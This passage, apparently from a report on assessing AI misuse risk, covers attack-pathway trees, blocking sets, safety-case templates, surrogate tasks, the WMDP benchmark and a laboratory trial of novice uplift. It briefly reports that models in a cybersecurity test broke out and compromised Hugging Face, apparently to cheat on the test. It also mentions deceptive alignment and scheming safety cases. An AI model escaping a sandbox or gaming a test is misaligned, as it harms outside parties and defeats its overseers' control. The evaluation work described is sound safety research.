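The model with the lower score may even be more dangerous. In another example by Ackerman and colleagues, 100 questions are divided into ten groups, each measuring a different aspect of risk, such as accuracy, novelty or potential damage. One model correctly answers four questions in every group, for a total of 40. The other correctly answers every question in five groups, for a total of 50, but none in the groups for damage and uplift. Ackerman and colleagues leave open which model is more dangerous. If the groups were ten necessary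 steps, the model that scored 50 would fail at five of them, while the other would have some chance at each.

Overlapping questions cause a different distortion, which Ackerman and colleagues call multicollinearity. A single underlying ability, or "meta-prompt", may determine the answers to 10 or 20 questions. Suppose 20 of 100 questions about the office theft depend on reading a network diagram. A model that learns to read one could raise its score from 40% to 60%, which looks like broad progress but reflects one new ability. If those 20 questions formed one of ten equally weighted groups, the score would rise by 10 points instead, and the assessor could see which group had improved.

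Grouping doesn't help if the 20 questions are spread over many tasks, which is probably the case for questions that depend on a general skill such as troubleshooting. Ackerman and colleagues reduced the overlap somewhat by asking their experts to list only tasks specific to biological attacks.

### When to stop

An assessor can combine the rules in SaferAI's two papers into a procedure for each step:

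1. Leave the step whole if an expert can estimate it, or somebody can write a task for it, and AI would help with all of it in much the same way.
2. Leave it whole if the actor would nearly always succeed without AI. SaferAI doesn't estimate AI's effect on steps with a baseline chance of at least 85%.
3. Leave it whole if there are records of how often it succeeds but not of how attackers do it.
4. Otherwise, divide it into parts that are all necessary or into genuine alternatives. Leave out parts that are merely helpful, that count the same failure twice, or whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path.
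5. Estimate the whole step separately and compare the result with the combined estimate for the parts.

The fifth step adds a quick check for the multiplication trap to SaferAI's rules. If the estimate for the whole is 0.5 but the estimates for the parts multiply to 0.24, at least one estimate is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

In the office example, the assessor following the procedure divides "get into the file server", because an AI system may help much more with exploiting a software flaw than with getting a colleague's password. She leaves "find the file" whole, since she already has a task for it. Whether to divide "remove a copy" is less clear. She should separate sending the list out from photographing the screen if the AI system could do the first but couldn't help the temp with the second.

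The main weakness is that the procedure relies on judgement about what an expert can estimate. An expert may feel confident about a broad question because she has overlooked what makes it difficult. The judgement about where AI would help can also go out of date, so an assessor who left a step undivided in 2025 would have to review it for each new generation of models.

The 85% cut-off can lead an assessor to miss a large effect when several steps meet it. If an attacker already has a 0.85 chance of completing a step, AI help with that step can raise the overall chance of success by at most 18%. But the chance of completing five such steps is only 0.44, so an AI system that made all five certain would more than double the overall chance. The assessor should therefore multiply the probabilities of all the steps she plans to ignore and apply the cut-off to the product. She also has to recalculate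 the product for each actor, because a step that a ransomware gang nearly always completes might stop an amateur.

The procedure also tends to leave out adaptation. The assessor keeps the arithmetic manageable by avoiding parts that would send the attacker down a different path, but real attackers change course when something fails. No set of fixed steps would measure that ability, so she also needs some end-to-end tests.

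## Which branches get tests

A divided pathway usually has more leaves than an assessor can test, and which ones she should test depends on what she wants to claim. To show that a harm is possible, she needs evidence that an actor with the model can complete one route, meaning a minimal set of leaves that suffices for the goal. To argue that the model can't enable the harm, she needs a blocking set, meaning a set of leaves whose failure stops every route, and she has to show that the actor, not just the model, fails at those leaves. The model's failure at a step doesn't keep the actor from completing it if he can do it himself or pay somebody else to.

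Suppose the office's courier carries boxes out of the building every evening, and nobody searches them. He could take out a drive with the price list on it unnoticed, so his chance of removing a copy is 1. But he has no password and doesn't know how to exploit a software flaw, so his chance of getting into the server is 0. If he would find the price list 80% of the time once he was in the server, his overall chance without AI is 0 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.

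For the courier, an assessor has to test both entry steps in the office tree, stolen credentials and the software flaw, which together form a blocking set. Removing a copy is a blocking set by itself and needs only one test, but he doesn't need help with it, so she would learn nothing about him even if the model failed that test every time. The only other blocking set is finding the file, which he can usually do alone.

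She should test them with the courier and the model working together. He fails alone, and the model may too, but together they might succeed if the model writes a convincing request for a password and he knows which colleague would answer it.

She also has to find out what the courier could buy. In one of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios, criminals buy stolen credentials. If he can afford a working password, he can steal the list without AI, so no blocking set remains, however the model performs in tests. The developer could then claim only that the model adds little, and would need an uplift comparison to support that.

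Showing that the theft is possible takes less work, because one way in is enough. If the courier and the model get in through the software flaw in 20% of attempts, the courier's overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.16, and the assessor can skip the credentials test.

### A template for arguing inability

Arthur Goemans and colleagues set out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, published in November 2024. They start from the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide it until each part is specific enough for evidence to support it:

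1. They separate conventional attacks from novel ones.
2. They divide conventional attacks into risk models, each with an actor, a method and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert looks for and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
3. They turn each risk model into proxy tasks with a pass mark. The example has two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
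4. They choose the settings for the tests, such as a fully automated run or an experiment with human users.
5. They compare the results with the pass mark. The claim holds if the system can't raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

Each division also needs a side claim that nothing important is missing. Goemans and colleagues assume some of these side claims without evidence, including the claim that they have identified every major reason a test might understate a model's ability.

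The safety case template doesn't include tests for novel attacks, because nobody can list them in advance. Instead, the developer monitors how people use the system, revises the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and keeps a plan for taking the system offline. The template records possible failures of an argument as "defeaters", and this part has two serious ones. Harm could come faster than the developer can react, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw them.

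For conventional attacks, Goemans and colleagues advise testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a system that can't enable these is unlikely to enable harder ones. This rule saves a lot of work, but it assumes that AI systems find the same things hard as people do. GPT-5.5, for example, reasoned well about biology but indented its code wrongly. The rule also suits novices better than experts, because a model that can't help a novice with every step of a simple attack could still help a skilled group with the one step it can't do alone in a difficult attack.

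The template's example has a similar problem with substitutes. Its proxy tasks count as adequate if failing either the discovery or the exploitation challenges means that the risk model is of no concern, which makes discovery and exploitation two separate blocking sets. But attackers can often skip discovery, because many organisations are slow to fix flaws that are already public. Google's records of AI misuse include attackers researching publicly reported vulnerabilities. A model that can't find new flaws but can exploit known ones would pass the safety case and still be useful to these attackers.

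Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability case less credible, and that experiments may not reproduce a real attacker's motivation. Evaluators might also choose tasks that the system does badly on, because the company wants to deploy it. The template covers increases in an attacker's skill better than increases in the number of attacks, and it treats each claim as either true or false. They consider completeness perhaps the core challenge, because a developer can't easily know whether it has found all the relevant risk models.

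Another assumption, in a footnote, is that many acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. If a developer accepted 20 independent risks, each with a 1% annual chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in a year would be about 18%.

### How later work used the template

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign probabilities to the template's claims. They took a small fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, and calculated how confident a developer must be in each to be 95% confident in the whole. The answer was about 99.3%, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubt about each component. With 95% confidence in each component, multiplying gives 70% for the whole.

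They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on claims about future events, and a complete safety case has far more than seven components. They also say that the result depends on the argument's structure. Several different arguments for the same claim could help, as could a weaker claim, such as that the chance of damage above a certain amount is at most some percentage.

In an AND/OR tree, a second blocking set can provide that different argument. If an actor has two separate blocking sets and the developer is 90% sure of each, the chance of being wrong about both is 1%, provided the two arguments don't share a mistake. The courier has only one blocking set, so an error about either of the two ways in would invalidate the case.

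Barrett and colleagues also recommend bringing in outside "safety-case red-teamers" to find defeaters. They would be especially useful for checking the choice of tests, where the developer's incentives are worst.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* was a proof of concept, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* noted in January 2025 that AI companies had not yet published a comprehensive safety case. Google DeepMind has since made an inability case for scheming, which is a different risk from misuse. For misuse, Shah and colleagues describe an inability case based on proxy tasks closely correlated with the dangerous capabilities, and another kind of case that relies on control measures.

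*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) takes the second approach. The developer only has to show that the model with its safeguards doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above some threshold, even if the model has the dangerous capability. This approach has become more important as models have improved. Once OpenAI had declared that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, it could hardly argue that the model was unable to help attackers. Branches still matter in a safeguards case because a developer has to decide which requests to block, and blocking one branch achieves little if the model will help with another.

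Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticises the foundations of such work and draws on assurance methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The paper's case study combines CBRN capabilities with deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Goemans and colleagues would put CBRN and loss of control in separate safety cases, so a pathway involving both might not be covered by either.

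### Three sets of selection rules

Assessors who aren't writing a safety case also have to leave things out. Three of the projects described earlier published their rules for doing so.

| | Google DeepMind | Biothreat Benchmark | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules apply to | Types of cyberattack | Tasks in a bacterial attack | Combinations of actor, target and method |
| Past frequency | Common types first | No rule | Common combinations first |
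| Severity | Severe types first | No rule | No rule, but the models estimate damage later |
| Expected help from AI | Types that AI could help with substantially | Experts rate each task from "none" to "extensive" | Drop a combination if AI would add a negligible amount |
| Other rules | Concentrate on bottlenecks | Essential or preferred; dependence on agent, objective or pathway | Drop unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates |

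SaferAI needed its filters to cut the many possible combinations of attacker, target and method of attack down to nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues sort attackers into five levels and targets into four groups, which makes 20 pairs before they add a method.

The tags in the Biothreat Benchmark are the most useful for finding blocking sets, although Ackerman and colleagues didn't design them for that purpose. An "essential" task that applies to every agent, objective and pathway belongs to every route, so it is a blocking set by itself. An essential task that depends on the pathway belongs beneath an OR node, and failing it blocks only that pathway. A task that is "preferred but not necessary" makes success more likely, but an attacker can do without it, so it belongs to no route. All the tagged examples in the published sample are preferred tasks that concern avoiding discovery.

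An assessor with access to the full list could therefore start with the essential tasks that apply everywhere and cross out those the actor can already do or buy. The tags don't cover what the actor can already do or buy.

Ackerman and colleagues used the ratings of AI's potential to decide how many query writers to assign to each task. Tasks that AI might affect extensively got five, including at least two experts, instead of the usual minimum of three. They call the ratings "hardly a definitive judgment". Using them to allocate effort is safer than using them to drop tasks, because a task wrongly rated low gets fewer queries rather than none.

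### What the rules leave untested

An attack may be rare because it is difficult, and AI could make the most difference to difficult attacks. Suppose thieves used a stolen password in 95 of 100 recorded office thefts and exploited a software flaw in the other five, because few thieves know how to exploit one. An assessor who tests only for help with stolen passwords will miss an AI system that teaches everybody to exploit software flaws. *ABC-Bench* recommends basing threat models on both past bioterrorist attempts and what new technology could make possible, which would partly correct the bias toward common methods.

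SaferAI's realism filter removes attacks on critical infrastructure by hobby hackers because they generally can't carry them out. Yet Goemans and colleagues use a technical non-expert attacking critical infrastructure as the main example in their template. The two projects have different aims. SaferAI wants to estimate annual losses, and such rare attacks add little to the present total. They matter a great deal in an inability case, where the developer has to show that the model won't make them possible.

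Murray and colleagues also give a practical reason for the omission. If no hobbyist attacks a certain kind of plant today, the baseline is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. Somebody has to guess how many would try once AI made it feasible. The team paired some scenarios to see whether AI would let the same attackers move from small targets to large ones. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for infrastructure. They say analysts would need a different approach for entirely new kinds of attack.

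All three sets of rules also depend on a guess about where AI will help, which is what the tests are meant to measure. If experts wrongly believe that AI is useless for a step, they may never run the test that would correct them. Assessors could check for this with little extra work by testing a few randomly chosen excluded branches on each new generation of models.

Some branches pass every rule and still go untested because no suitable test exists. Murray and colleagues looked at 24 cyber benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. They wanted tests with fixed scoring and rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or language models as graders. Those standards are reasonable, but a test of social engineering (manipulating people) usually needs somebody to judge whether a message is convincing. Their most striking result, the large increase in losses from phishing,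 is therefore based on some of the least relevant tests.

Google DeepMind's benchmark appears to have the same gap. Phishing is one of its seven attack types, and its records include criminals using AI to make fraudulent emails more persuasive. But the techniques that Rodriguez and colleagues list as representative of their tests are technical, even at the delivery stage, and none involves deceiving a person.

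The Biothreat Benchmark instead leaves out queries that anyone could easily answer without AI. That makes sense if the actor is a person with a search engine, who gets no uplift from AI on those queries, but it would be a mistake in a test of an AI agent that acts alone, because the agent has to complete the easy steps too. Ackerman and colleagues prefer tasks that will stay the same for five years, which also excludes methods that depend on very new technology. They warn that attackers may be more motivated than benchmark writers to find unusual pathways.

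### What the actor already has

Whether a branch matters also depends on who is attempting the harm. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, describes this using a gate and a ladder. The *gate* is the point beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how difficult the harm is to achieve, not how many people would suffer. The *ladder* is what the actor needs to reach the gate: money, expertise, equipment, materials, staff and access. Most actors already have some of these, and an AI system may provide some of what they lack.

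The next table applies this to the office. One AI system raises the chance of removing a copy to 0.9, and another raises the chance of exploiting the software flaw to 0.6. The network administrator can already open the file, but security staff watch what he sends out, so his chance of removing a copy is 0.5. The temp can try both ways in.

| Actor | Without AI | With the system that helps removal | With the system that helps entry |
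|---|---|---|---|
| Temp | 0.176 | 0.317 | 0.288 |
| Courier | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Administrator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The first system gives the courier no help, and the second gives the administrator none. An assessor comparing how dangerous the systems are has to specify which actor is using them. An average over the three actors would hide the reason for the difference.

Biology has comparable cases. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found that the models had no significant effect on whether participants completed several stages of the work. A novice with a protocol still has to do the practical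 work, while the protocol might be the last thing missing for somebody who has laboratory skills but can't plan the work.

According to Ackerman and colleagues, a small terrorist cell would benefit most from help acquiring and weaponizing any agent at all, whereas a state might want help with industrial production. They argue that tests should cover low-skilled actors because these actors are more likely to attempt an attack, gain more from AI and can still do substantial harm.

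The ladder is easier to explain to a policymaker than an AND/OR tree, but it can't show alternative routes, and "distance to harm" can mislead readers who measure it by counting rungs. An actor who lacks three things he can buy is closer to causing harm than one who lacks a single thing nobody will sell him. Musheno gives no formula for the distance, but he lists what an evaluation should measure, including the bottleneck that the model weakens, the human interventions and physical constraints that remain, and whether the same capability would help defenders.

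The analysis changes again when the model is the actor. Musheno describes how models broke out of an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. No attacker with his own money and skills was directing them, so the models had to carry out most of the steps themselves.

### Reporting an untested branch

An assessor who leaves out a branch still makes an assumption about it. Leaving out a necessary step overstates the danger, which is usually tolerable in a safety argument, but leaving out an alternative route can make a dangerous model look safe.

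She can make the assumption visible by calculating the result twice, with the untested leaf at 0 and then at 1. Suppose the courier and the model fail in all 50 attempts to exploit the software flaw, and she has no test for getting a password out of a colleague. The 50 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The courier's overall chance is then at most about 5% if she counts getting the password as impossible, and 80% if she counts it as certain. An honest report would give both figures, and she can use the gap between them to decide which test to write next.

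The report should also say why a branch was left out. If the reason is that the courier can do this without AI, readers can check that. If no benchmark exists, saying so may prompt someone to build one. If experts thought AI wouldn't help, the report should date their opinion, because it may be out of date by the next model. Righetti sets a good example by naming at the outset some pathways that his estimates leave out. The sample wording in *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly says that a virology test doesn't specifically cover pathogens that have been used as weapons.

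Full disclosure could help attackers, however. Ackerman and colleagues withhold their ordered list of tasks because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack, and a detailed list of untested branches could show an attacker where a developer's safeguards are likely to be weakest. For biological and chemical risks, a developer could publish the stage of each untested branch and the reason for omitting it, and give the details only to vetted reviewers.

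## Harmless tasks that stand in for hazardous steps

Some branches go untested because carrying out the step would be dangerous or illegal. An assessor can often test these with a *surrogate task*, a proxy task in which harmless material or content replaces the hazardous kind. The test in the office example is a surrogate because it uses a dummy price list. The AI system has to search the same kind of folders, but nobody is harmed if it succeeds.

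To make a surrogate, the assessor first names the ability that the hazardous step requires. "Making the agent" is too broad, but she can test "handling living samples without contaminating them". She then looks for a safe, legal task that requires the same ability, such as an exercise from a university laboratory course. Finally, she checks the match, either by asking experts whether someone who can do the harmless task could also do the hazardous one, or by comparing scores on the surrogate with scores on sensitive material that only vetted people may see.

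| Kind of surrogate | What replaces the hazard | What the test tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Questions on neighbouring topics | Whether anybody could act on the answers |
| Laboratory | Harmless organisms and standard procedures | Getting materials, working in secret, connecting the steps |
| Computing | Isolated machines with dummy data | Real defenders and the disorder of a real network |

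In computing, a stand-in task can match the hazardous step very closely, because the harm depends on the target. A model that breaks into an exact copy of a company's server takes the same steps it would need to break into the real one. In biology, the material itself is dangerous, so the assessor has to replace it, and the replacement may be easier or harder to work with.

### What a pass or a failure tells the assessor

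A surrogate's difficulty determines which results are informative. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular actor could do the hazardous step with AI help, and can choose between two surrogates. The numbers in the first two rows are invented, and those in the other two are calculated from them.

| | Easier surrogate | Harder surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if he could do the hazardous step | 95% | 50% |
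| Chance of passing if he couldn't | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that he could do the step, after he passes | 45% | 81% |
| Chance that he could do the step, after he fails | 4% | 18% |

A developer who wants to argue that a model can't enable a harm should choose a surrogate task that is a little easier than the real step, because a model that fails the easier task would probably fail the real one too. Somebody who wants to show that a model is dangerous needs a harder surrogate, for the same reason in reverse. An assessor who picks a task because it was available, without knowing whether it is easier or harder than the real step, can't tell which conclusion the result supports.

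### WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy; Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure hazardous knowledge with public multiple-choice questions. It distinguishes general textbook knowledge, specialised knowledge that is close to weapons work, and the dangerous details themselves. The questions cover only the specialised knowledge, and the paper treats scores on them as evidence of how much a model knows about the dangerous details.

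The question writers kept close to the hazard in three ways:

- Precursors: they asked about work that somebody would have to understand before moving on to the hazardous kind.
- Neighbours: where the questions in a field range from safe to very sensitive, they asked about topics near the boundary.
- Components: they asked about one part of something that does harm only when it is complete.

The team began with threat models for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and experts wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question, and the team removed any that an expert flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two further experts judged whether each question revealed too much, and lawyers reviewed the set under US export rules. The full set had 4,157 questions, according to one version of the paper,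 and cost over $200,000 to produce. The biology and chemistry sets that developers now use are smaller.

This caution left the biology set thin at one of the stages where help would matter most, because Li and colleagues chose not to add questions about releasing pandemic agents. The cyber set is uneven because it emphasizes weaponization and finding vulnerabilities, which the team considers the hardest part of many attacks. About 65% of its 2,225 questions cover these topics, and only 21 cover reconnaissance. Ackerman and colleagues complain that WMDP seems to concentrate on sophisticated biological threats and neglects what a low-skilled attacker would ask.

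The team checked whether its public biology questions were a good stand-in for the 122 it had removed as sensitive and kept private. It tested two small open models on both sets before and after "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove knowledge. On the public questions, one model fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Their scores on the private questions were similar to their public scores both before and after unlearning.

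This is a sensible check, because a public test would be a bad surrogate if unlearning could lower its scores while leaving the sensitive knowledge intact. But two models tested twice give only four comparisons. The unlearning also removed a good deal of introductory virology, so it would probably have lowered scores on almost any test of the subject. And since both sets were multiple-choice, the agreement shows that scores on one predict scores on the other, but not that either predicts what a person could do with the answers.

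Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps. WMDP is thus an easier surrogate in the sense of the table above, and its most informative result is a failure. Capable models no longer fail it. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives these scores for four models that anyone can download:

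| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

The first three are 2025 models, so they are no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the same pattern across biology benchmarks, reporting that AI systems get close to perfect scores on most of them and clearly outperform experts, although most systems did worse than experts in early 2023. Developers still run the test, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on it.

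A high WMDP score is now weak evidence that a model could help an attacker. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (September 2026) tested a non-generative model, which picks answers rather than writing text. The model scored 85.2% on the biology questions, about level with Llama 4 Maverick, and 63.4% on the cyber questions, but it could hardly coach an attacker because it can't write a paragraph of advice.

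The same audit found that the model's confidence was less reliable on some tests than on others. When it was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 3.9% of the time on WMDP biology but 38.1% of the time on a set of questions about the biological literature. The second figure is very rough because it comes from only 21 answers, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about setting a threshold on one surrogate and applying it to another.

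### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Testing whether people can act on what a model tells them requires watching them work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest such trial so far, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups first had four hours of training in using language models.

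The trial had five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which resembles the laboratory stage of making a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

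Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, which was a significant difference. However, the team didn't correct for testing several tasks, and the people who stay in a trial aren't a random selection, so this result is weaker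 evidence than it looks.

After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the true effect is positive. The same model's estimate for the core sequence of three tasks was only 1.32, so an assessor shouldn't cube the 1.4, which would give nearly 3. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

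### What the null result supports

The trial was too small to estimate relative uplift precisely. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, while a panel of experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI gave no help, and the pooled estimate suggests there may have been a modest benefit.

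The trial provides better evidence about the absolute difference between the groups. A standard calculation from the published counts puts it between 10 percentage points worse with AI and 7 points better. That range excludes the gains of 15 to 22 points that the forecasters and designers had expected. It also falls below the laboratory threshold used by Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, which is a gain of 10 percentage points among science graduates. The participants were mostly students rather than graduates, but the trial is some evidence that the models of mid-2025 hadn't reached that threshold.

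It is not entirely clear whether the surrogate was easier or harder than the real task. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, no need to buy anything and no reason to hide, and the team had simplified some of the work. These conditions made the surrogate easier, so failure at it is stronger evidence that the participants would also fail at the real task. But they worked alone and had only 156 hours. An attacker with a year and two accomplices would have more chances to learn from mistakes, with or without AI.

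The team also made the tasks "chemically and biologically discontinuous", so that nobody could use the output of one task as the starting point for a hazardous next one. This was a good safety decision, but it made the trial somewhat less realistic. The trial tested the leaves of an AND node separately, and participants never had to connect the steps into a single project.

### Why quizzes and laboratories disagree

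Novices do far better with AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. If both results are right, a developer can't use a knowledge surrogate to estimate uplift in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices don't know enough to notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, so part of the work is already done before the model is given them. The trial's records fit this explanation. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right materials, because models often recommended the wrong ones for assembling DNA. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while the group without it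 became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though much of the work is judging cells by eye. But people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

### Studies since the trial

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer systems make fewer errors in the kind of sequence analysis that held participants back. They also say that earlier laboratory studies, including one by Anthropic, were brief or had at most ten participants. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Reflection's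 published trial had no laboratory work, so it couldn't measure manual skill, access to materials or whether any of the protocols would work.

Other developers have used written plans as the surrogate. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, reports a larger study of this kind. One group of non-experts planned an attack with a model, and another planned without one. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second, so the team could separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts who didn't know which group a plan came from scored its accuracy and completeness and estimated the chance that each step would succeed.

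By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. This is a good reason not to infer uplift from the quality of a model's answers. A large gap remains, because an expert who gives a plan a 30% chance of success is guessing how its author would perform in the lab. Even for harmless tasks that people could observe, expert forecasts for the internet group in Hong and colleagues' trial were nearly twice the actual rate.

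### How the match fails

A standard laboratory exercise is usually very well documented because thousands of students do it every year. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, but a hazardous procedure is unlikely to have a good instructional video. A well-documented surrogate can therefore hide uplift by giving the internet group help that an attacker wouldn't have. It can also exaggerate uplift, because models learn from the same documentation and may be much worse at obscure work. Assessors can test which effect is stronger with several harmless tasks that range from common to obscure. If the AI group's advantage grows as documentation becomes scarcer, the standard exercise understated the danger.

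Unwritten know-how is harder to handle, partly because experts misjudge it. The trial's designers expected novices to struggle with growing cells, since people traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The other tasks were harder than the experts and a pilot had indicated. Assessors therefore shouldn't rely on an expert's opinion that two tasks need equal skill. They could run a larger pilot without AI to measure how hard the surrogate is, and ask experienced workers who have lawfully done both kinds of work to compare them step by step.

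Almost every surrogate also leaves out the need for secrecy. Li and colleagues point out that somebody making a chemical weapon would have to work outside regulated laboratories and avoid attention, which makes several steps harder. In an office test, the assessor can include secrecy by running monitoring software and counting a detected theft as a failure, but she can't ask volunteers to buy restricted materials covertly. In the study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a separate panel of operational experts estimated how likely the authorities were to stop a plan at each phase. These estimates are only judgements, but they are better than assuming that a covert programme would succeed as often as a laboratory test.

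Two tasks that need identical skills can still differ in how often models refuse them. In the *Code World Model* tests, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry ones, and the other three models refused none. Safeguards that allow a harmless question may still block the hazardous one, in which case the surrogate overstates how much help a user would get. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that Grok 4.6 refused requests based on their purpose, helping to neutralise a toxin or virus but not to redesign one. A surrogate that asked only for neutralisation would measure the skill without triggering the refusal.

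The remedy is to measure ability on the surrogate with safeguards off, and to measure refusals separately on requests that look hazardous. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers. Removing these filters wouldn't be enough for every model. According to LatchBio, nearly all of Grok's refusals come from the model itself, while the other models in its study depend mostly on outside moderation. To test the full ability of a model like Grok, the developer has to supply a version that it hasn't trained to refuse.

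### When the test itself is dangerous

A surrogate task can still cause harm if it is poorly designed or contained. The OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, so giving a model a simulated target doesn't guarantee that it won't attack real ones. In biology, the test material is the greater worry, because anyone who reads a good set of questions about a weapons programme can learn what the question writers think an attacker needs to know.

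Ackerman and colleagues published their framework's categories and elements, which add nothing of substance to the open literature, but restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint. Li and colleagues removed dangerous questions one by one, which addresses individual questions that give too much away, but not a list that is dangerous because it is complete and in sequence.

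The restriction seems right, but it limits outside criticism. In the same paper, Ackerman and colleagues count it as a strength that other researchers and policymakers can criticise their architecture, because it is explicit. Those outsiders can criticise the categories, but they can't tell whether the 117 tasks include a needless step or omit an important one, the criticism that would matter most to somebody looking for a blocking set.

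Li and colleagues object to private tests more generally. When WMDP was released, developers mostly used their own confidential evaluations of a few specific pathways, so other scientists could neither check the results nor use the tests to develop safeguards. Secrecy can also hide simple mistakes. The inconsistent figures in the Biothreat Benchmark pilot were noticed only because the results for each category had been published.

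Once a test is public, developers can train models on it. Li and colleagues intended WMDP partly for this purpose, as a target for unlearning. But after a developer has trained a model to do badly on WMDP, a low score no longer shows by itself that the model lacks hazardous knowledge, so the 122 private questions become more useful. Even if the model has lost the knowledge, people who have its weights may be able to teach it back, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this.

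Developers could disclose much more without revealing sensitive questions or other hazardous content. For example, they can report the number of questions, the human baseline, the safeguards in place and the result that would have changed their minds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. The researchers chose these three because they were relatively detailed, but according to the Amazon and Nemesys study, none of them met the standard in full.

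Hong and colleagues show how open a trial can be when its harmless surrogate tasks are well chosen. They registered their plan before the trial began, published the analysis code, and had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publication. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the work and had a seat on that board, but the funders had no authority over the design. Outsiders can check almost everything about such a trial except how well its harmless tasks match the hazardous ones. A developer could show both sets of tasks to vetted reviewers and publish their verdict on the match, including any disagreements.

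## Scoring partial progress through multi-step tasks

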